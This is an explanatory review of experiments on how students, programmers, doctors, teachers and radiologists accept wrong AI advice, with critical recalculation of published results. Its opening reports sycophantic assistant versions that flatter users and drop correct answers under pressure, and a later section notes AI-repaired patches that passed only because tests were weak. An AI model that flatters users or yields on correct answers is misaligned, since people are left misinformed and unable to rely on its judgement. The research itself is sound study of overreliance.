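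Flattery may do more damage when a reviser cannot see the problem herself. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. A reviser can also argue an assistant out of a valid criticism. In a test with factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version of the assistant still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Yet people may not choose the assistant that keeps giving the right answer under pressure. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions and rated the objective one as the least respectful and least satisfying.

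### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

When students answer questions with AI help, researchers can compare how often the students accept right and wrong advice because each question has one correct answer. However, the students have no draft to revise.

In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), Krupp, Steinert and colleagues gave 39 students with a background in physics and related subjects 30 minutes to solve four problems adapted from the Physics Olympiad. The 27 students who could use ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the 12 who could use a search engine averaged 1.83. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and most of the search group took part online, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

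Physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct. Students rated 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the incorrect ones as good. These two percentages appear to exclude neutral ratings, since otherwise about 64% of all ratings would have been positive, not the actual 47%. Students were also rating each reply, not the final answers, although 62% of the final answers came from ChatGPT.

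In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when a chatbot gave wrong answers. They used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three studies, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to the rest.

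People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the 79.8% overstates the harm, and accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

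Access therefore added 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and cost 14.3 when it was wrong. The net effect is zero when the share of wrong answers, q, satisfies

(1 − q) × 25.2 = q × 14.3

which gives q ≈ 0.64. If people treated the chatbot the same way whatever its error rate, it would have to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the questions before access made people less accurate on average. The low break-even standard comes from the questions, which most people got wrong on their own. A writer whose sentences are mostly correct has less to gain and more to lose.

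In the second study, some people had 30 seconds per question. In the third, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right. The table compares how often people who consulted the AI accepted its answers, and gives d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
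| Krupp and colleagues (ratings) | 91% | 57% | 1.16 |
| Shaw and Nave, study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Without pay and feedback, people in Shaw and Nave's studies were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Under time pressure, they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the time limit did not significantly affect this difference. With pay and feedback, they became better at telling the two apart, following more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

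### Whether students know how much they rely on AI

In Ren (2026), *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, 342 undergraduates answered 24 questions on reasoning, reading data and judging the credibility of claims. Two-thirds of the students first chose an answer alone, then discussed the question with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and gave a final answer. The mistakes were ChatGPT's own, and its final recommendation was wrong on a third of the questions.

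Students accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations. A group that first had to answer three short questions, including what would make them reject the recommendation, accepted 39.7%.

Ren gives no acceptance rate for right recommendations, and the other published figures are too inconsistent to calculate one. In the group without the extra questions, ChatGPT was right on 66.3% of questions and the students' final answers were right on 72.4%. To reach that accuracy while accepting 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, the students must have accepted at least 90% of the right ones. Their final answers would then have matched ChatGPT's on about 81% of the questions, but the reported figure is 59%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or misdescribed, so the 62.4% also deserves caution.

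Ren mainly wanted to find out whether students knew how much they relied on ChatGPT. After each question, students rated its influence on their answer, and Ren compared these ratings with how often their answers matched its recommendations. The correlation was weak (0.24), but stronger in the group with the extra questions (0.51). Ren concludes that students tended to underestimate their reliance.

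The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because a student who had chosen B before ChatGPT recommended it would count as relying on ChatGPT. If she truthfully reported no influence, the comparison would count her as unaware of ChatGPT's influence.

The effect on confidence is easier to interpret, and it matters because people who feel sure of a change have little reason to check it again. Students who used ChatGPT without the extra questions reported a final confidence of 76.1 out of 100, against 68.4 for those who worked alone. In Shaw and Nave's first study, access to the chatbot raised confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

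### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Shaw and Nave's third study combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of the two helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. People answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, regardless of how often it had argued for the right one before.

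When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that information, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a good record made the assistant no more persuasive. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so people had little knowledge of their own to help them catch a false argument.

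Trust in the assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Writers seldom get such evidence. Someone who sends off a report with a wrong fix in it may never hear about the mistake. If a reader does object, the writer may not remember that the assistant suggested the change.

### Error rates, stakes and time

The researchers decided how often the help would be wrong, sometimes through their choice of questions. Half of the passages that Galletta's checker flagged were correct, and Krupp and colleagues picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly. These experiments therefore cannot show how often people normally receive wrong advice. People with a more accurate assistant might also check less and accept an even larger share of its wrong suggestions.

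People probably accept wrong AI feedback more often when little is at stake. Ren's students received the same course credit however many answers they got right. In the third study by Shaw and Nave, a small payment with feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. Someone revising a job application or a thesis has a stronger motive to check, but motive is not always enough. Students in the trial by Tao and colleagues accepted most of the flawed suggestions for their own research drafts.

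Most of these tasks also took less than an hour. One of the physics students in Krupp and colleagues' study reported handing more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out. A student with a week to revise an essay can look up a reference, ask a teacher, or reread the text after a night's sleep. Students can also use the same assistant for months, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that makes them better at spotting its mistakes or less inclined to look for them.

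## Experiments with programmers

Programmers can check a suggested change by running the code. An automated test gives a program a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Many teams run hundreds of these tests after every edit. If tests reliably catch wrong feedback, that feedback should do less harm to programs than to essays.

### A review comment that breaks correct code

This Python function works out how many pages a website needs to show a list of items:

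```python
def pages_needed(items, per_page):
    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. Adding `per_page - 1` first makes the result round up, so 21 items at 10 per page need (21 + 9) // 10 = 3 pages. Suppose an AI reviewer comments, "The extra term inflates the count. Integer division already gives the number of pages, so simplify this to `items // per_page`." This is a false alarm with a wrong fix, but it sounds reasonable because the new version is shorter and gives the right answer whenever the last page is full.

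The programmer accepts the change and runs two tests:

```python
assert pages_needed(20, 10) == 2   # passes before and after the change
assert pages_needed(21, 10) == 3   # passes before, fails after
```

The second test fails because the new code returns 2, which leaves no page for the twenty-first item. If she had written only the first test, it would have passed and she would have kept the faulty code.

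### Repairing vulnerable code

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because a program can work perfectly for ordinary users and still let an attacker in. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to catch such cases. Participants repair existing code, which is closer to revising a draft than the usual task of writing a new program, but they ask an AI assistant for help rather than receiving unrequested comments.

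So far the researchers have reported a pilot with eight PhD students. The main trial is to have 60 freelance developers. Each student got four Python programs from real open-source projects and had 20 minutes to find and repair the security flaw in each, without being told what it was or where. Students repaired two programs by hand and two with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is much weaker than current ones. One group used the model on the two programs that the other group repaired by hand, so the researchers could compare work with and without AI for each program and each student.

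The study tests every patch in two ways. Functional tests check that the program still works, and security tests attack it to see whether the flaw remains. Students could run some of the attacks themselves, but others, the "ghost tests", ran only once, on the final submission. These hidden attacks catch patches that block one known attack but leave the weakness open. For example, a program that should open files in only one folder might reject paths containing "..", which lead to the parent folder, but still follow a shortcut to a file outside that folder.

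Biolo and colleagues use the term "fake fix" for a patch that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. They predicted that people with the assistant would produce more fake fixes.

| | By hand | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs attempted | 16 | 16 |
| Passed functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed functional and security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
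| Mean time in minutes | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The difference is the opposite of what was predicted, but it is far too small to support a conclusion. If fake fixes were equally likely with and without the assistant, both fake fixes would be among the hand-made patches about a quarter of the time (16/32 × 15/31 ≈ 0.24). If one assisted patch in ten were a fake fix, 16 attempts would produce none about 19% of the time. More of the assisted attempts also ran out of time, which left fewer assisted patches that could be fake.

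The pilot does not show whether the assistant made students overconfident, because they rated how helpful it was but not how sure they were of their patches. Some said they knew little about the databases and flaws involved, so they trusted the assistant's output with little checking. They also noticed that changing a single line could sometimes make the visible tests pass, and were unsure whether such a patch was correct.

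Wrong or useless advice is common enough in this kind of work to matter. Biolo and colleagues cite an observational study by Steenhoek and colleagues, in which 17 professional developers tried an AI tool that looks for security flaws in their company's code and proposes fixes. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems.

### An assistant that recommends MD5

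In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of these, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to wrongly recommend MD5, an old hash function. A hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string so that a website doesn't have to keep the password itself.

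MD5 is so fast to compute that someone who steals the stored strings can test billions of guesses a second. Safe storage needs a deliberately slow function, such as bcrypt or Argon2, and a different random value (a *salt*) added to each password. The salt prevents thieves from looking up the results in a ready-made table.

A site that uses MD5 still registers users and logs them in, so it would pass ordinary functional tests.

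The researchers tried security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes security advice) and NIST (the US standards agency). These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about the AI's suggestion still accepted a weak one, mistakenly thinking it was secure. Many of them were confident in their choice.

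Biolo and colleagues cite this as evidence that neither warnings nor prompts overcame overreliance. They are right insofar as a third of the people who had been told about the problem still made the mistake. But the 32% alone does not show how many people the measures helped, which also depends on how often developers accepted the same advice without them.

Lack of knowledge may explain why some people ignore such a warning. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, set 80 freelancers a similar task with ordinary AI assistants. About half showed misconceptions about password security. The researchers asked 41 developers whose code gave passwords no real protection to revise it, and 35 did so while six declined. Several of the six trusted Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

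Yardim and colleagues randomly assigned developers to four groups. One was told to use AI, one to store passwords securely, one to do both, and one was given neither instruction. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | First submission | After any revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

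Asking for security clearly helped. Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI improves security when developers are asked for security, because those in the last group who used AI scored higher than those who did not. That comparison is weak because the developers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and six of the seven who ignored it also submitted unprotected passwords. Comparing the randomised groups is fairer, and there the average scores were lower among people told to use AI, both before and after revision.

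The same researchers watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory. ChatGPT gave one student secure code that used bcrypt with a salt. The student could not install the necessary library and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT then offered code that used SHA-256, another fast hash function, with no salt. The student copied this code, which avoided the installation problem but removed most of the protection. Another student used everything in a ChatGPT reply except its recommendation of bcrypt, which was the only part that would have made the passwords safe.

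### Three early experiments that disagreed

Between 2022 and 2023, three teams asked whether code assistants make programs less secure, and each reached a different conclusion. All three studied people writing new code.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The table shows the share of secure answers, some of which did not fully work.

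| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Limit file access to one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Add commas to a number | C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

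The evidence for less secure code is weaker than the table suggests, because only 14 people worked without the assistant. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and security training, the overall effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The paper also gives conflicting figures for the database task. In its text, 7% of people without the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 36% of those with it. Its table gives 21% for the unaided group, which fits the other published figures better. With 21%, the difference between the groups would no longer be significant.

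In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little difference in security bugs between people with and without a similar assistant. Students had two weeks to write the functions for a shopping list in C, and were given a set of functional tests. Among the 58 who completed code, those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it. Students in the assisted group had written 63% of the bugs in their code themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. However, 105 students had signed up, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

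Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, gave 25 people two problems in C. GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, made no major difference on the easier problem, but people who had it tended to write more secure code on the harder one. The researchers suggest that people struggling with a hard problem concentrate on making the program work and forget about security, a lapse that did not affect Copilot's code.

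Language and task probably explain part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the same people used the same model for a C task and a database task. On the C task, they did about as well as people without the model. They never copied its code directly for that task, partly because it often answered in JavaScript or Go, so its suggestions had little chance to do harm. On the database task, they copied many suggestions that worked but joined the user's input directly into the database command. An attacker can exploit such code by typing part of a command into a form.

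Memory-handling mistakes are also so common in C that an assistant may have little room to make things worse. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, gives this as one reason for caution about his team's result and says the answer could be different for server-side web code.

The studies also used different models. Perry and colleagues found more harm than Sandoval and colleagues did, and they used a more powerful version of Codex. A better model might do more harm if people find its wrong answers easier to use. None of the three teams changed the model while keeping the task the same, so their results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Some of the disagreement could also be chance, because the studies had so few participants.

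### What later experiments added

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Among the 138 whose code worked, the average security score out of 5 was 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI. The differences were not statistically significant.

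About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those using the free version of Gemini and 20% of those using the paid version. But more than 90% of every group left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Gemini may therefore have helped with well-known problems but not with a less familiar one. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but experience in security made no significant difference.

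False confidence also persisted in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), in which 44 professional developers did some tasks with Copilot and some without. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, although they knew the researchers would assess security. Many did not realise that their code was insecure.

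Taken together, the later experiments are consistent with the view that developers who do not know what to look for will miss the same flaws with or without AI. They do not support the general claim that assistants make code less secure.

### Beginners

Beginners have the least knowledge for judging a suggestion. *The Widening Gap* (Prather, 2024) studied them in 21 laboratory sessions, using observation, interviews and eye tracking. Earlier research had found that beginners often misunderstand the problem they are solving, or think they are making progress after running a test when they are not. Students who struggled still had these difficulties when they used AI, and the tools could worsen the difficulties or create new ones. For example, a student who has misread an exercise may get a complete program that solves the wrong problem. Students had AI in every session, so the study shows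 how they went wrong but not how they would have done without it.

Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied a related problem with more than 900 students in an introductory course. Students described a task to an AI model, which wrote the code, and could then run prepared tests on it. When the code was wrong, they reported clarifying their instructions and rereading the problem more often than tracing the code or examining the tests.

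Rewording the request was often sensible, because the students' most common mistake was leaving out important details and the software did not let them edit the code directly. But a student who rewords the request after every failed test may never find out what was wrong with the code, and she will be poorly prepared to judge the next version.

### How far tests protect programmers

One participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues received message-signing code that would not run because it lacked a line to load a library. The participant fixed this after seeing the error message, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed, but it was still insecure. Another participant tested the C function that adds commas to a number, but did not discover from the tests that it reserved too little memory.

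Automated tests make checking much easier. In the earlier formula for when a check is worth making, q·s·h, they also raise s, the chance of exposing an invalid suggestion, but only for faults that a test covers. For other faults s stays near zero, and a passing test can falsely reassure the programmer. Biolo and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models repair real software, which found that 31% of the patches counted as successful had passed because of weak tests.

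A test also protects better if the programmer writes it before she sees the AI's suggestion, using her own knowledge of what the site should do. If the AI reviewer in the page-counting example also writes the tests, they may require two pages for 21 items, and the faulty code will then pass.

Writers have a few comparable checks, such as recalculating a total, looking up a reference, or comparing a number in the summary with the one in a table. But no program will reliably detect that an edit has turned "found no significant difference" into "proved that the drug has no effect". Programmers have an advantage when they can state in advance exactly what the code should do. When nobody has thought to test for a weakness, they depend on someone recognising the mistake, as writers do.

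## Experiments with doctors, teachers and other professionals

Professionals should recognise wrong advice more often than students or beginners do, because they know the subject and make similar judgements every day. Several teams have tested this by giving doctors, radiographers and teachers advice the researchers knew was wrong.

In most of these experiments, people saw the advice together with the case, before forming their own view. The researchers can't know what each person would have decided without the advice, so they estimate the harm by comparing groups of people or sets of cases. The radiographers described below answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, which is closer to revising a draft.

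### Doctors with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Recommendations from ChatGPT-4o were available from the start of each case, and the doctors could consult or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

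Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the scoring rules. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. They also listed findings for and against each diagnosis, earning one point if these were partly correct and two if fully correct. They could earn up to two points for choosing the most likely diagnosis, and more for proposing sensible next steps. A doctor who adopted a wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn some points.

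| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which neither group's advice contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three cases, at about 28 points each. But a doctor who notices one error may distrust the sound advice that follows, so some of the loss may have come from the cases without errors.

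According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only these participants, their loss on a flawed case was about 40 points.

The errors probably lowered some doctors' scores a lot and others' very little. The standard deviation of the scores was 30.5 in the group with planted errors and 19.7 in the other group. If every doctor had lost the same 28 points on each flawed case, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 24.

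The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had taken the course. The same team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a nudge for doctors who had already received AI training.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points measure wrong advice against right advice. That gap has two parts:

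right advice − wrong advice = (right advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

The gap between doctors' accuracy with sound advice and with flawed advice includes both lost help and harm compared with working alone. Suppose doctors would score 85% on a case with sound advice, 75% without advice and 57% with flawed advice. Of the 28-point gap, 10 points are lost help and 18 are harm. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered accuracy to 61.7%, below that baseline, so wrong advice can leave professionals worse off than no advice.

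### Too much trust in machines, or in any advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues may have measured the effect of inaccurate information in general rather than the effect of automation. A doctor misled by ChatGPT might have made the same mistake after reading the same paragraph in a colleague's letter.

Doctors may follow wrong AI advice because they trust machines too readily, or because they accept any plausible advice that arrives before they have thought about the case. The patient is equally badly off either way, but the remedy may differ. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI makes sense if they trust machines too readily, but it may not address the main cause if they would accept plausible advice from any source.

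To decide between the two explanations, researchers need to present the same right and wrong advice to different people, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Define the loss as accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice. The part due to automation is then

loss with the AI label − loss with the human label

If this difference is zero, the wrong advice does the same damage whoever is supposed to have given it.

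In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight cases from chest X-rays. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half of the doctors saw it labelled as AI output and half as an experienced radiologist's opinion.

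Doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other doctors. On the two cases with wrong advice, about 28% of radiologists got both right and 28% got both wrong, so as a group they were right about half the time. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong, which implies that they were right about 38% of the time. Some doctors would have made the same mistakes without advice, but the experiment did not measure how many.

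The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. Similarly, a writer who says she distrusts her AI assistant may still accept many of its edits.

This result supports the objection, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label. Each doctor saw only two wrong recommendations. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the effect of wrong advice on the odds of a correct diagnosis had differed between the labels by a factor of almost two.

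A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find that doctors who were not radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when the advice carried the AI label. Giving the advice more weight could only help them because all of it was correct, but it would hurt them if the advice were wrong.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

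*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of labels, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Before giving their own mark, the teachers saw a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was always wrong, and the researchers randomly attributed it to a colleague or an AI grader. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list beside the exercise that showed which of its five answers were correct.

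The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off in either version.

| Version | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
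| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had given it. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger error, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the average error under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference.

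The finding qualifies the objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. The AI label increased teachers' error, but most of the error occurred without it. Teachers were 1.38 points off when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and the AI label added 0.30. No group marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so part of the 1.38 may reflect how strictly teachers mark anyway.

The evidence that the AI label matters only for harsh marks is less secure. The interval for the lenient version includes an effect of 0.30. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions in a combined analysis. But the separate estimates differ by 0.41, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

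A harsh mark resembles a false alarm, and a lenient one resembles false reassurance. Under both labels, teachers removed roughly half of the error in the harsh mark but less than two-fifths of the error in the lenient one. Lenient errors are also less likely to be discovered later, because students may complain about a mark that is too low, but few will report one that is too high.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence is confusing, because the paper links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh version but also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions. Teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

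The label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance, but the results are no evidence that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

### Radiologists after ten correct suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether experience protects people from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. A system they believed to be an AI suggested a category for each image. The radiologists saw the suggestion while reading the image and did not record their own answer first.

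The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After the ten correct suggestions, the radiologists had learned to expect better advice than they got on the next 40 mammograms, where only 70% of the suggestions were right. Under a simple rule of probability, someone who starts with no opinion and sees ten successes in ten attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability 11/12, or about 92%. Something similar can happen when a writer finds an assistant reliable on routine paragraphs and then uses it on a technical section, where it makes more mistakes.

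Nobody knows how much the good start contributed, because every reader had it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment on arguments from an AI assistant, a good record did not make the assistant more persuasive.

The two columns of the table also describe different mammograms. The radiologists did not read any of them unaided, so the drop of up to 60 points includes the loss of the help that a correct suggestion gives. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, which would have added to the drop. Even so, a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to explain unless many radiologists followed the system's wrong suggestions.

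Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got only 45.5% of these mammograms right, and that estimate is imprecise because there were only five such readers. Experience made a clear difference when the system suggested a category that was too high. On the researchers' measure of how far such suggestions swayed readers, the inexperienced scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

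Radiologists can also miss cancers when an AI fails to flag them. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. In the assisted readings, the readers saw any AI prompts from the start. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles the missed warnings in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

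### Radiographers who answered first

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, mostly in the UK and Ireland. Each looked for fractures or other abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm and hand, drawn at random from a set of 21.

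For each image, participants first decided alone whether something was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis of the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen an AI that did well in the laboratory but poorly on these hospital images, rather than planting errors. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

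| | AI right: before | After | AI wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Wrong AI diagnoses reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3. Students also said more often than radiographers that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind (32.7% against 19.3%).

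The net loss was about 8% of initially correct answers for everyone and 16% for students. The 8% figure is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard's work gives for clinicians who abandon a correct decision because of wrong advice.

The first answers also show that comparing only final answers can be misleading when some cases are harder than others. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, a difference of 18.2 points. Their final accuracy differed by only 5.1 points (62.6% against 57.5%) because the examinations that the AI got wrong were easier for people, whose first answers were 13 points more accurate on them. In an experiment without first answers, such as the one with mammograms, a difference in difficulty could distort the result in either direction.

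The before-and-after comparison is also flawed, because the "before" figures come from answers about single images and the "after" figures come from answers about whole examinations, which contained at least two images. The extra images should have raised accuracy, so some of the 13.4-point gain may come from them, and the loss from wrong advice could be larger than 4.8 points. Participants gave a verdict on the whole examination just before the AI gave its diagnosis, but Rainey and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis.

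The loss is also less certain than the gain. The researchers report a statistically significant change in accuracy when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and the second result is based on only nine examinations. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone or home computer, which probably explains some of the low accuracy throughout.

Trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, although nobody told them which diagnoses were correct. They may have lost trust when the AI contradicted them or when its heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of the image. Similarly, a writer revising her draft can suspect that AI feedback is unreliable when a comment misquotes her.

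Wrong advice did far less damage here than in the experiment with mammograms, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether answering first protected the radiographers. The radiographers worked with a visibly unreliable AI and chose between two answers, while the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions and chose among several categories. To isolate the effect of answering first, an experiment would have to vary only the order of judgement and advice.

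### Management consultants

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one of the best-known early experiments on professionals and generative AI, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants could use GPT-4. On a set of ordinary tasks, such as developing and presenting ideas for a new product, they worked faster and produced better results than those without it.

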